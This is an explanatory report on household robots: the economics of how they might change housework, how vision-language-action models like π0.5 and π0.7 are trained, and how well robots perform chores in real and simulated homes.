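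In the model, leisure is a fixed share of the day, so every hour saved on housework goes into paid work. The model can therefore show whether robots would reduce housework, but not whether they would give anyone more free time.

### Why an unattended robot might be different

Ramey's elasticity of 0.8 comes from machines that need a person to run them. Even if washing machines were free, a load would still take 22 minutes of somebody's time, and a second machine wouldn't shorten the folding. Once a family has one washer and one dryer, more equipment can replace very little of the family's time, which is what a low elasticity means.

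A robot that did the whole load alone would compete directly with the person, as a hired cleaner does. The family could give it one load in ten or all of them. If it did the job as well as a person, the family would use whichever was cheaper, so the elasticity of substitution for that chore would be extremely high. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) makes a similar distinction for paid work, treating robots as a separate kind of capital because they replace human labour more readily than traditional machines do.

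Supervision and failures lower the elasticity again. If each load needs two minutes of checking and has one failure that takes five minutes of a person's time, seven of the 22 minutes remain, however cheap the robot becomes. The household's overall elasticity is also an average across chores, so a robot that could fold clothes but not cook would raise it only somewhat.

But a low elasticity doesn't prove that a new machine saves no time. Greenwood and colleagues assume that machines and time combine in fixed proportions, so neither can replace the other. Housework still falls steeply in their model because electric appliances bring new proportions that require fewer hours. Ramey studies the effect of known kinds of machine getting cheaper, while Greenwood and colleagues study the arrival of a better kind. A home robot would probably bring new proportions and then get cheaper.

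### Cleaner clothes instead of spare time

One objection is that families will use robots to raise their standards, as they did with appliances. In *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, the sociologist Allison Daminger describes how it became unacceptable to wear the same shirt for days.

Families would have to wash about three times as much to cancel the saving from a robot that still needs seven minutes of a person's time per load. Davis's study gives some idea of how much more they wash when washing gets cheaper. In 1997 the 95 Kansas households got free high-efficiency washers, which cut the cost of water, energy and detergent from 11 cents a pound to 4. They washed 5.6 per cent more clothes. All of the increase came from fuller loads, not extra ones, and the new machines had bigger drums, so the lower cost alone may have had a smaller effect.

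The trial mainly made water and power cheaper, but time was 79 per cent of the cost of washing, so the full cost, including time, fell by only about 13 per cent. Washing therefore rose by roughly 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in full cost. If the same ratio held for a robot that halved the full cost, families would wash about a third more, and at seven minutes a load they would spend nine minutes on washing for every 22 they spend now. This extrapolates well beyond what Davis tested in Kansas, but it suggests that higher standards would use up only some of the time saved.

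Other chores may respond more to gains in efficiency. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), by Michael Blank and coauthors, used internet browsing records to follow American households that took up ChatGPT. These households did more leisure browsing but spent as long as before on digital chores. SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where Blank is a fellow, reports that ChatGPT made people 76 to 176 per cent more efficient at those chores. If so, the households must have done many more of them in the same time.

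Growing demand for housework takes up much less of people's time when the machine works alone, because the robot does the extra washing, as robot vacuums did the extra floor cleaning in the British trial.

The objection is harder to answer when the new demand is for chores that didn't exist before. In *Automation and the fall and rise of the servant economy*, Krenz and Strulik (2025) model American households in which machines reduced the need for servants between 1900 and 1960, while newly created household tasks kept the split between paid and domestic work almost constant. A robot that gains skills through software could take on some new tasks as they appear. But much of the growth was in shopping and child care, which a machine that folds and scrubs wouldn't do.

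### Home-made against bought

Ramey's elasticity measures how readily a household swaps time for machines. A second elasticity measures how readily it swaps what it makes at home for what it can buy, such as a home-cooked dinner for a restaurant meal. Jones, Manuelli and McGrattan (2015) show in *Why Are Married Women Working So Much?* that this second elasticity can reverse the effect of better home technology.

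If home-cooked and bought dinners are close substitutes, a machine that makes cooking easier gives the family a reason to eat at home more often, so housework goes up and paid work goes down. If home and bought goods are complements, meaning that people want more of both together, better machines free time for paid work. When neither holds strongly, hours hardly change and families produce more at home in about the same time. Jones and colleagues write that the best estimates point to substitutes, which would mean that better machines increase housework instead of freeing people from it.

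Jones and colleagues also tested the case that favours machines. They assumed that the two kinds of goods were complements and cut the price of all household equipment by 77 per cent, the fall that Greenwood and colleagues had used for appliances. In the model, married women's paid work rose by about four hours a week between 1950 and 2000, or nearly five when the goods were even stronger complements. The actual rise was 16.7 hours, from 8 to 24.7. A small fall in wage discrimination against women explained the pattern much better. Jones and colleagues attribute the larger effect in Greenwood and colleagues' model to its assumptions. Wives in that model either have a job or don't, with no part-time work, and families have only two ways of running a home, so beyond a certain point better machines don't help them get more from it.

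To match the real rise with technology alone, Jones and colleagues had to assume that households became five times as productive over the half-century, on top of ordinary progress. Appliances raised productivity far less than that. Even a flawless robot that did all the cooking, cleaning, laundry and washing-up would fall short. It would remove 73 of the average American's 119 minutes of housework, making each remaining minute about 2.6 times as productive. If the robot didn't cook, the figure would be 1.5.

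All this weakens the case that robots would lead more people to take paid jobs, but it does less to weaken the case that they would reduce housework. If a family ate at home more often because a robot cooked, its housework would increase only if the robot needed enough help. A robot that worked alone would let the family eat more home-cooked dinners without spending more time in the kitchen.

### Reaching the same place in smaller steps

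A family can shorten the 22 minutes of work per load of laundry without a general-purpose robot. A combined washer-dryer removes the two-minute transfer between machines. With a laundry service that collects dirty clothes and returns them folded, the family still has to gather the clothes, put them away and spend a couple of minutes at the door, which takes perhaps ten minutes in all. That saves 12 minutes a load, compared with 15 for a robot that fails once per load. The family also doesn't have to buy a machine or fix a robot's failures, such as a sleeve caught in the dryer door.

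Specialised robots could make laundry services cheaper. Gobano's towel folder handles the same item all day, which is the kind of work single-purpose machines do best. If laundries automate folding before homes do, households could send out the largest remaining part of the chore without needing a robot at home. Many American families sent their laundry out before they had washing machines.

A general-purpose robot has an advantage in the small jobs that no one would send out or hire a person for, such as clearing the table, picking toys off the floor or moving the wet clothes at eleven at night. A collection service can't do those, and a house full of specialised machines would still need someone to carry things between them. Time diaries don't show how many of the 119 minutes go on such jobs, because they record whole activities like "laundry" and "kitchen clean-up" and not the trips in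 between.

*Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports that a San Francisco company is selling cleaning by humanoid robots as a service. A household might therefore meet its first humanoid much as it would meet a new cleaner. The change would be small for that household, even if the robot were a large technical advance.

### Chores that people like

Some housework is worth doing for its own sake, but all the models above count an hour of cooking only as time lost. Reid defined domestic labour more carefully, making delegation depend partly on a family's "personal inclinations".

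Most farm wives in the 1920s survey liked cooking best, and another 13 per cent preferred looking after children. If people today keep the cooking and hand over the cleaning, laundry and washing-up, a robot would do a third of housework rather than 61 per cent. Many people would probably also rather do the gardening and look after pets themselves.

Older appliances suited people who want to cook rather well, because they often did the tedious step and left the rest. Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* mentions cooks who had to beat egg whites with a fork for an hour to make an angel food cake. An electric mixer removed the hour of beating, and the cook still made the cake. A robot would be most useful to these people in a similar role, chopping onions and washing pans. They would be in the kitchen anyway, so the robot's ability to work unattended would matter much less.

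## How do robots learn to do chores?

Chopping onions and washing pans take skills that nobody has managed to write down as rules, so most companies train robots by example, often with recordings of people steering the robots through the task.

### Why chores are harder than mathematics

In 1988 the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that computers did well at things people find difficult, such as chess and IQ tests, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This is now called Moravec's paradox, and it still holds for robots. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that robots that can do backflips still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water.

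Physical Intelligence, a company that makes general-purpose software for robots, attributes the paradox to evolution in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Human ancestors handled objects every day and almost never solved equations, so people use their hands well without knowing how. Nobody can describe exactly how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan, and nobody posts such instructions on the web. Language models learned from the huge amount of text people had already written, but no comparable collection of recorded movements existed for robots.

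Chores also bring difficulties that a factory avoids. A robot has to pick up a spoon by the handle and a plate by the edge, even from a pile of dirty dishes. Unlike a wooden block, which can rest on only six sides, a towel can crumple in countless ways, and each may need a different first grasp. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, according to the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*. Every home also keeps different things in different places, so the robot has to work out where the laundry basket is and that dirty shirts belong in it.

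### From an instruction to a movement

Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released in April 2025, is a vision-language-action model that can attempt to clean kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model works.

1. Four cameras, one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist, take pictures. Sensors measure the angles of the joints. The software converts the pictures, the measurements and the instruction into tokens, the small units of data that language models also use.
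2. A vision-language model, a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the web, outputs the next sub-step in words, such as "pick up the pillow".
3. A smaller network called the action expert takes the pictures and the sub-step and outputs an action chunk, which is a list of 50 commands covering the next second. Each command contains 18 or 19 numbers that set the arm joints, the two grippers, the height of the torso and the speed of the wheels.
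4. Simple motor controllers move the joints towards those targets while the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats.

In symbols, the model splits the problem into two parts:

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ)

Here o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction, s is the sub-step, a is the action chunk, and each π is a probability. The action expert uses the sub-step ("pick up the pillow") but not the instruction ("clean the bedroom"), so if the model picks the wrong sub-step, the arms will do the wrong job, however skilfully. Splitting the task this way lets each part learn from different data. Pictures from the web help the model learn that pillows belong on beds, and recordings from quite different robots help it learn to grasp them.

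The network also needs time to compute each chunk. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, measured a delay of 108 milliseconds per chunk, or about five commands. Robots that waited for each chunk paused visibly between movements, so their robots keep carrying out the old chunk while the network computes the next one. During training, the network receives the first few commands as fixed and learns to continue from them, so that the two chunks join smoothly.

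The newer *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) keeps this design and adds a short memory of up to six past pictures from each camera, taken one second apart, which helps with jobs like searching for an object. The model has about 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), including 860 million in the action expert. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands of each chunk before it switches to a newer one.

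### How noise becomes a movement

People do the same job in different ways. If half of them reach around a cup to the left and half to the right, a network that learned the average movement would drive the gripper into the cup. π0.5 and π0.7 avoid this with flow matching, a method that *π0* (2024) introduced to vision-language-action models. The network learns to turn random numbers, step by step, into one of the movements that people demonstrated.

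Each training example starts with a demonstrated action chunk A, a chunk of random noise ε of the same size, and a random number τ between 0 and 1. The software mixes them:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(A^τ, o, τ) − (A − ε)‖²

Here v_θ is the network's output and θ stands for its parameters. The difference A − ε is the straight path from the noise to the demonstration. The double bars with the square measure the size of the error across all the numbers in the chunk, and E means the average over many demonstrations, noises and values of τ. In words, the network looks at a half-finished movement and predicts which way to push it. (The papers on π0 and π0.5 print the target as ε − A, but generating a movement requires A − ε, the form in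 *ScaleVLA* (2026).)

To produce a movement, the robot's software draws fresh noise and repeatedly adds a small push of size δ:

A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δ × v_θ(A^τ, o, τ)

π0.5 takes ten of these steps and π0.7 takes five. Suppose one number in the chunk starts at −0.4 and the right value is 0.8. The path is 1.2 long, so ten steps of 0.12 cover it. In the case of the cup, the early pushes aim between the two routes because the noise could still become either. As the numbers drift towards one route, the pushes aim at that route more and more, and the gripper goes left or right instead of through the middle.

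π0.5 has to learn words as well as movements, so its training minimises the error in its text plus α times the flow-matching error. For the first 280,000 training steps α is 0, and the model learns movements as if they were text, which is faster. But generating movements as text is too slow for a moving robot. For the last 80,000 steps, Black, Brown and colleagues therefore added the action expert and set α to 10.

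Flow matching doesn't depend on the size of the network. *ScaleVLA* applies it to a model with 552 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as π0.7, and trains only the part that outputs movements.

### Making use of bad examples

A robot that learns by imitating clumsy demonstrations becomes clumsy itself, so developers have usually thrown poor recordings away. This wastes data that is expensive to collect, and recordings of failures show situations that a robot will meet again.

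For π0.7, Ai and colleagues kept the poor recordings and labelled them. The labels give each recording's length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and mark the stretches where the robot made a mistake. The network receives these labels along with the instruction, so it learns to tell a slow, sloppy fold from a quick, neat one. When the robot is working, its software always sets the labels to quality 5, no mistakes and a speed faster than about 85 per cent of the recordings for that task.

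The team tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They sorted the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30 per cent, the best 50 per cent, the best 80 per cent and all of them. With labels, the robot kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality fell. Without labels, extra data could make the robot's performance worse.

π0.7 can also receive a picture of the goal. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle, whereas a picture of the gripper holding it does. A separate image-generating model, which has learned from web images and videos, draws what each camera should see a moment later. It draws a new set whenever the sub-step changes or four seconds have passed. In one experiment, the training data showed robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave and never back. When the researchers asked for the reverse,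 the robot needed the generated pictures to succeed.

π0.7 can learn some new chores from spoken-style instructions alone. Ai and colleagues had no recordings of a robot cooking in an air fryer. When asked only to load a sweet potato into one, π0.7 made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person coached it with commands such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used the coach's commands to train the part of the model that chooses sub-steps, and the robot did about as well without the coach. A household robot could in principle learn chores this way without anyone steering its arms. But Physical Intelligence later found two recordings in its data of a robot closing an air fryer, so π0.7 did have some relevant experience.

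### Where the examples come from

Teleoperation gives the most direct data because it records the pictures and the exact motor commands together. It is also slow, since an hour of data takes at least an hour of a trained person's time. The roboticist Benjie Holson, quoted in Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, lists other limits. Operators can't feel what the robot touches, have little control over individual fingers, and seem to achieve a precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels.

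π0.5 needed surprisingly little teleoperation of the kind of robot it was meant for. Black, Brown and colleagues used about 400 hours of mobile manipulators doing chores in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from elsewhere, including robot arms fixed to tables, laboratory recordings and captioned web pictures. To see whether these mattered, the researchers left them out one at a time and asked the robot to put unfamiliar kinds of object in a drawer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives the results: 94 per cent success with all the data, 74 per cent without web data, 49 per cent without the laboratory recordings and 31 per cent without the fixed arms in other homes. A robot can evidently learn a good deal from machines with different bodies.

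Video of people doing chores would be far cheaper to collect than robot data, because people do chores anyway. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues gave people head and wrist cameras, reconstructed their hand positions, and trained π0.5 on the data as if a person were one more type of robot. Three to five hours of video per task were enough to improve the robot's performance.

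| Task, with the new element shown only in human video | Score without the video | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table of new kinds of object | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The video helped only when the model had first learned from a wide variety of robots, places and tasks. When that earlier training was narrower, the model represented human hands and robot grippers as unrelated. The researchers also could not tell from the video how far a hand was open, so the robot learned from robot data alone when to open and close its gripper. It used the video mostly to learn where to go and what belonged where.

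The chip company NVIDIA has used much more data. Its *EgoScale* (2026) trained a model to control robot hands with many joints, using more than 20,000 hours of first-person video, and found that the skills carried over to the robots better with more video.

Simulation can produce endless practice at almost no cost, and Goldberg agrees that it works well for flying, walking and backflips. It works badly for handling objects, because nobody can measure or model friction and tiny deformations accurately enough. A robot that succeeds in simulation may therefore drop a real cup. Ai and colleagues do not list simulation among the sources of π0.7's data.

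Robots can also learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and adjusts its behaviour according to a score. A robot that only copies people can't become better than they are at steering it, and reinforcement learning offers a way past that limit. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) let robots practise folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. Operators watched some of the attempts and took over when things went wrong.

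A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until the job was done. The researchers used it to judge each short run of movements:

advantage = reward over the next N steps + V(later) − V(now)

V is minus the predicted number of steps remaining, and every step costs 1 point. Suppose the network predicts 100 steps remaining and, ten steps later, predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot made more progress than expected. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 150, the advantage is −10 − 150 + 100 = −60. Each example includes the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold for that task. Human corrections always count as positive. When the robot is in use, it receives the positive label, much as π0.7 receives a request for quality 5.

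This practice more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption. But the robots practised each task separately, and people had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. Practice is also harder with wine glasses than with shirts, because a mistake can break the glass. Physical Intelligence later used recordings from the practised robots to train a single model, π0.7, which matched them at all of these tasks.

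Video prediction is the newest approach. The models that *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) calls world-action models use flow matching to learn to predict both what the cameras will see next and how the robot should move. 1X, which makes a home humanoid called NEO, has developed a related system that generates a video of the robot doing the requested task, then uses another network to work out the movements that would produce it. These models can learn from any video, even one without motor commands, what usually happens when someone pulls a drawer. Their weakness is probably similar to that of simulation, because a predicted video can look right and still get the grip slightly wrong.

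### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg doubts that there will be enough data soon. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset that Goldberg knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of data. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots as ChatGPT was trained on would take about 100,000 years.

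Goldberg doesn't expect it to take that long, and accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. The calculation assumes that collection never speeds up, but it already has. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data in one year. If the total doubled every year from Goldberg's starting point, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. If it grew tenfold every year, it would take five.

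| Data | Hours | Years, counted day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Chores by mobile manipulators in about 100 homes, for π0.5 | 400 | 0.05 |
| Robot demonstrations for π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| NVIDIA's first-person human video | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| Scale AI's robot data | 100,000 | 11 |
| Parcel sorting by the robots of Ambi Robotics | 190,000 | 22 |
| YouTube | 300 million | 35,000 |
| Text and images for a large vision-language model | 900 million | 100,000 |

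Hours alone are a poor measure of how useful training data is. Ambi, a company that Goldberg co-founded, has 22 years of data from parcel-sorting robots, but that data is unlikely to teach a robot to fold a fitted sheet. Variety seems to matter more. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, π0.7 did far worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth.

Robots may not need as much data as language models. Models like π0.5 start from a network that has already learned from the web what a dishwasher is, so the robot data only has to teach it to move. Physical Intelligence tested this approach in December 2025 with its "Robot Olympics", a set of everyday challenges that Holson had proposed because they seemed beyond current methods. They included spreading peanut butter, using a key, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. The company trained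 its existing model on under nine hours of new data for most tasks, and the robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average. A model with the same new data but no earlier robot training did not succeed at any task.

That is good evidence that general robot data makes new skills much easier for robots to learn. It is weaker evidence that such data can make robots reliable, because a robot that fails half the time is far from being able to finish a load of laundry unattended, and nobody knows how much more data that would take. Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs, using conventional engineering to make the robots reliable enough to sell, and letting them collect data while they work. Ambi's parcel sorters and Waymo's driverless taxis already do this. Companies that put early robots in customers' homes hope to do the same with chores.

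### Learning to use hands without touch

Brooks, whose company made the Roomba robot vacuum, objects to the kind of data as well as the amount. In September 2025 he argued that robots would not learn to use their hands from video, the method Figure and Tesla were planning to use for their humanoids, because video leaves out touch. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a test from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches and took about four times as long.

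Brooks also rejects the comparison with language models. Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had already found good ways to record and represent them. Speech software, for example, builds on decades of work on telephone signals. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, so learning systems lack suitable data. Brooks therefore expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

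The Robot Olympics count against this argument. Holson, who works with Brooks, chose wiping glass and spreading peanut butter because they seemed to need a sense of force, and tasks with keys and socks because they seemed to need many-fingered hands. The robots had cameras and two-fingered grippers, and Holson conceded, in remarks reprinted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, "I was wrong on all those counts".

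Brooks could still be right about video, since those robots learned from teleoperation. In Kareer and colleagues' tests, human video helped most when the robot already had the necessary grips and had to use them somewhere new. NVIDIA's result challenges him more directly because it concerns jointed hands. The robots may also have had a crude sense of force, because the model receives each joint's position, and a joint that stops short of its target is meeting resistance. That would help a robot press a sponge against a pan, but it would help much less with noticing that a glass is starting to slip.

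The match test suggests that losing touch makes a task slower and less reliable before it makes it impossible, since the woman did light the match. The loss may matter little for folding towels, but it could matter a lot for handling wet glasses, fastening buttons or lifting a person. For those tasks, robots may need recordings of touch that hardly anyone has made yet. Brooks points to one attempt to make them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where researchers attach a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers with their own and feels some of the resistance at the joints, while the sensors record each contact.

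## How well do robots do chores in homes they have not seen?

Nearly every buyer's home will be new to the robot. Companies have tested robots in a handful of such homes and report success rates between about 60 and 94 per cent. Researchers have run far larger tests in simulated homes, where the best models finish only about a quarter of the chores they have not practised. The tests differ in what counts as a success, which robot does the work and how much training it had, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

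### Real robots in new rooms

In April 2025 Black and colleagues tested robots running π0.5 in homes the robots had not seen, on chores such as putting dishes in the sink and clearing a bedroom floor. They scored each object separately, so a robot that put away four plates out of five would score 80 per cent. π0.5 averaged 83 per cent and followed the instruction correctly 86 per cent of the time, which suggests that most failures came from choosing the wrong object or place and few from mishandling the right object. The company's announcement does not give the number of attempts.

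Few of these failures seem to come from the homes being unfamiliar. At simple tidying, π0.5 scored nearly as well as a model trained on recordings from the test home itself, once its own training data covered about 100 other homes. Both models still made many mistakes.

A year later Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms. Each of their 14 scenarios was a series of three to six instructions to tidy things, open furniture or wipe up a spill, and the score was the share of instructions the robot carried out. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. Across all their experiments, Ai and colleagues put the success rate at over 90 per cent for many tasks in the training data, and 60 to 80 per cent for new tasks or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar type of robot.

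New kitchen appliances were harder. To toast half a bagel, the robot had to open a toaster oven, put the bagel in, close the door, turn the knob, fetch a plate from a cupboard, take out the toast and put it on the plate. Ai and colleagues gave a point for each of these seven steps and reported the average share of points earned, so a robot that never served the toast could still score well. Jobs like this can take five minutes, and π0.7 could do them only with the kind of coaching it had needed for the air fryer. It did some short jobs, such as pushing down the plunger of a French press and wiping a pair of headphones, without coaching or recordings of those jobs.

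Ai and colleagues also had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. All their folding recordings came from other robots, mostly small, light ones, so π0.7 had to grip the cloth differently, from straight above. For comparison, they recruited ten of the company's most experienced remote operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots but had never folded a shirt with those arms. Each operator got three tries and no warm-up. A try counted as a success only if it had three folds within 5 inches (13 cm) of the right line and the top score for neatness.

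The operators succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time and π0.7 80 per cent. (No number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6 per cent, so the team presumably counted at least one extra attempt.) Thirty attempts leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. The operators were also steering an awkward machine by remote control, so matching them is a much lower standard than matching a person folding a shirt by hand.

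### A laundry in San Francisco

A robot folding clothes at Sea Breeze Cleaners worked by itself 92 per cent of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), which attributes the figure to Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. The robot ran the π0.6 model and belonged to Weave Robotics, which makes folding robots for homes and businesses.

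Weave describes the trial in a passage of *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026). It plots autonomy on a chart as a percentage of total working time, and does not state the 92 per cent figure in the text. By this measure, a robot could score 92 per cent and still need help with most garments, if the help was brief each time.

Weave also counted how often remote staff stepped in to get a presentable fold. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's early training halved these interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42 per cent. The scale on the chart of interventions runs to 20 a load, so a load probably still needed several.

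Weave's home model takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load, according to Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026). If it worked alone for 92 per cent of that time, a person would be steering it remotely for about two to seven minutes. Folding a modest load by hand takes about ten minutes.

The clothes at the laundry included shirts, shorts and trousers of many sizes and fabrics, so the job was much harder than the French robot's work with towels. But the robot did one chore, at a fixed station, with a model that had learned from the same company's robots, and it would have none of those advantages in an unseen home.

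Robots score higher still in industry. A robot from the company Ultra packed online orders for a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy, which would leave about 17 minutes of human control in eight hours. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. Both robots repeated a small range of movements in places engineers had prepared, so their scores are closer to an upper limit for kitchens than a forecast of how robots will perform there.

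### Simulated homes

A real-world test needs a robot, a home and somebody to put everything back after each attempt. A simulator can run thousands of attempts and start every model from the same position.

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany et al., 2026) built 2,500 virtual kitchens by combining 50 floor plans from American homes with 50 sets of fittings. It trained four models on 300 kitchen tasks, with 100 human demonstrations of each, and tested them on 50 tasks. The best model, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, completed 43.0 per cent of attempts at single skills such as opening a drawer. On jobs that combined several skills, it completed 9.6 per cent of attempts at jobs it had trained on and 4.4 per cent at jobs it had not. Its average across the 50 tasks was 20.0 per cent. The tests used kitchens from the training data, so the low scores cannot be due to unfamiliar rooms.

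*LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested new tasks separately from new rooms. It evaluated 12 models on 234 household tasks, using a simulated version of the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. Each model trained on 100 of the tasks, then had 20 attempts at each of those and 10 at each new one. The table shows five of the 12 models.

| Success rate (%) | Familiar tasks | New tasks, familiar rooms | New tasks, new rooms |
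|---|---|---|---|
| XR-1 (Xiaomi) | 80.2 | 25.2 | 8.2 |
| DM0.5 (Dexmal) | 77.9 | 16.6 | 15.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | 68.2 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 67.7 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| Diffusion Policy (a simpler imitation method) | 14.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Most of the drop comes from the new tasks. Moving to new rooms as well lowered the scores of DM0.5 and π0.5 by only one or two more points, though XR-1 lost two-thirds of its remaining score. The last column is the least certain, because it covers only 11 tasks and 110 attempts per model. DM0.5's 15.5 per cent represents 17 successes, all on the five tasks that combined several skills. It failed all 60 attempts at single skills, which one would expect to be easier. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on longer tasks exposed the robots to more varied positions and viewpoints. With so few tasks, the result could also depend on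 which ones happened to be chosen.

XR-1 did worse on familiar multi-step tasks when the scene looked different, as a family's kitchen can between breakfast and dinner. It completed 75.1 per cent of the tasks in the original scenes and 71.1 per cent after the researchers changed the textures and lighting. The score fell to 57.7 per cent when they also altered the cameras, and to 39.5 per cent when they added stray objects and lens distortion.

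The robot company X Square Robot found a similar pattern on a different set of 44 tasks in its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). The company collected training examples in a plain green-screen setting and then varied the background, objects, layout and robot. The best of four models succeeded in 53.9 per cent of attempts under conditions like those in training and 34.3 per cent outside them.

Robots have had mixed results on longer chores. In *RoboHome*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on six jobs that required a simulated G1 to walk through a home and handle things. They trained each model on 50 examples per job, which an AI coding agent had produced by writing programs to control the robot, and then tested it 20 times on each job. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts at taking out rubbish and at pressing a switch, 40 per cent at putting something away in a drawer,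 and 35 per cent at carrying a box and at putting something in the fridge. π0.5's success rates ranged from 15 to 60 per cent.

The lowest scores come from *WorldEdge* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five robot models in simulated homes without extra training for those homes. Software generated the homes room by room, and the robots attempted one task after another with nothing reset in between. None of the models achieved the whole goal of any task. A looser test counted any attempt that moved the right object by at least 3 centimetres. The best model, GR00T N1.7, passed this test on 34.2 per cent of tasks, even though it started next to the object. Many objects that seemed to have been picked up had only tipped over.

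The rooms may have caused some of the failures. Only 42.2 per cent of the rooms in these sequences passed every check on whether the objects were in place and a robot could get to them. But another system did much better in the same rooms. Shan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a general language model, ready-made skills for moving around, picking things up and putting them down, and let it decide which to use. It completed 60.4 per cent of the 149 tasks in the sequences, all of them easy, and 31.0 per cent of 29 single-room tasks of mixed difficulty. Most of its failures were in getting around and putting things down.

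General language models can also control a robot more directly. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had several of them control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Most specialised robot models succeed much less often on new tasks, although they were tested on different ones.

### Why one model gets such different scores

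π0.5 appears in several of these tests, which makes it possible to see how much a score depends on the test.

| Test | Robot | What counted as success | π0.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues, new homes | Real, arms on a wheeled base | Each object in its place | 83% |
| LocoManiLab, familiar tasks | Simulated humanoid | The whole task | 67.7% |
| RoboCasa365, single skills | Simulated arm on a wheeled base | The whole task | 39.6% |
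| RoboHome, six long chores | Simulated humanoid | The whole task | 36% on average |
| LocoManiLab, new tasks in familiar rooms | Simulated humanoid | The whole task | 13.3% |
| RoboCasa365, new multi-step tasks | Simulated arm on a wheeled base | The whole task | 1.2% |
| WorldEdge, relaxed test | Simulated Lift2 robot | Object moved at least 3 cm | 0.7% |

The first reason for the spread in results is that the tests were scored differently. Black and colleagues gave credit for each plate, while most of the simulated tests gave credit only for a finished job. If a robot handles each object correctly 83 per cent of the time, it will clear four dishes without a mistake in only 47 per cent of attempts.

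Results also depend on the robot. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 with a kind of robot and chores that were both in its training data. Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to a humanoid with legs and jointed hands, using only 51.5 hours of demonstrations spread across several sets of tasks and control systems. More data would have helped, since when Wang's team raised the number of demonstrations per task from 10 to 50, GR00T N1.7's average on single skills rose from 33.0 to 69.8 per cent.

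Most models in these tests are also open, meaning outside researchers can download and adapt them. RoboCasa365, LocoManiLab, RoboHome and WorldEdge all tested π0.5, but none tested π0.7, which did far better than π0.5 in its maker's own experiments. Simulated scores therefore probably understate what the leading companies' robots can do. Each company chooses which rooms and chores to test, so its own scores are probably higher than a buyer's robot would achieve.

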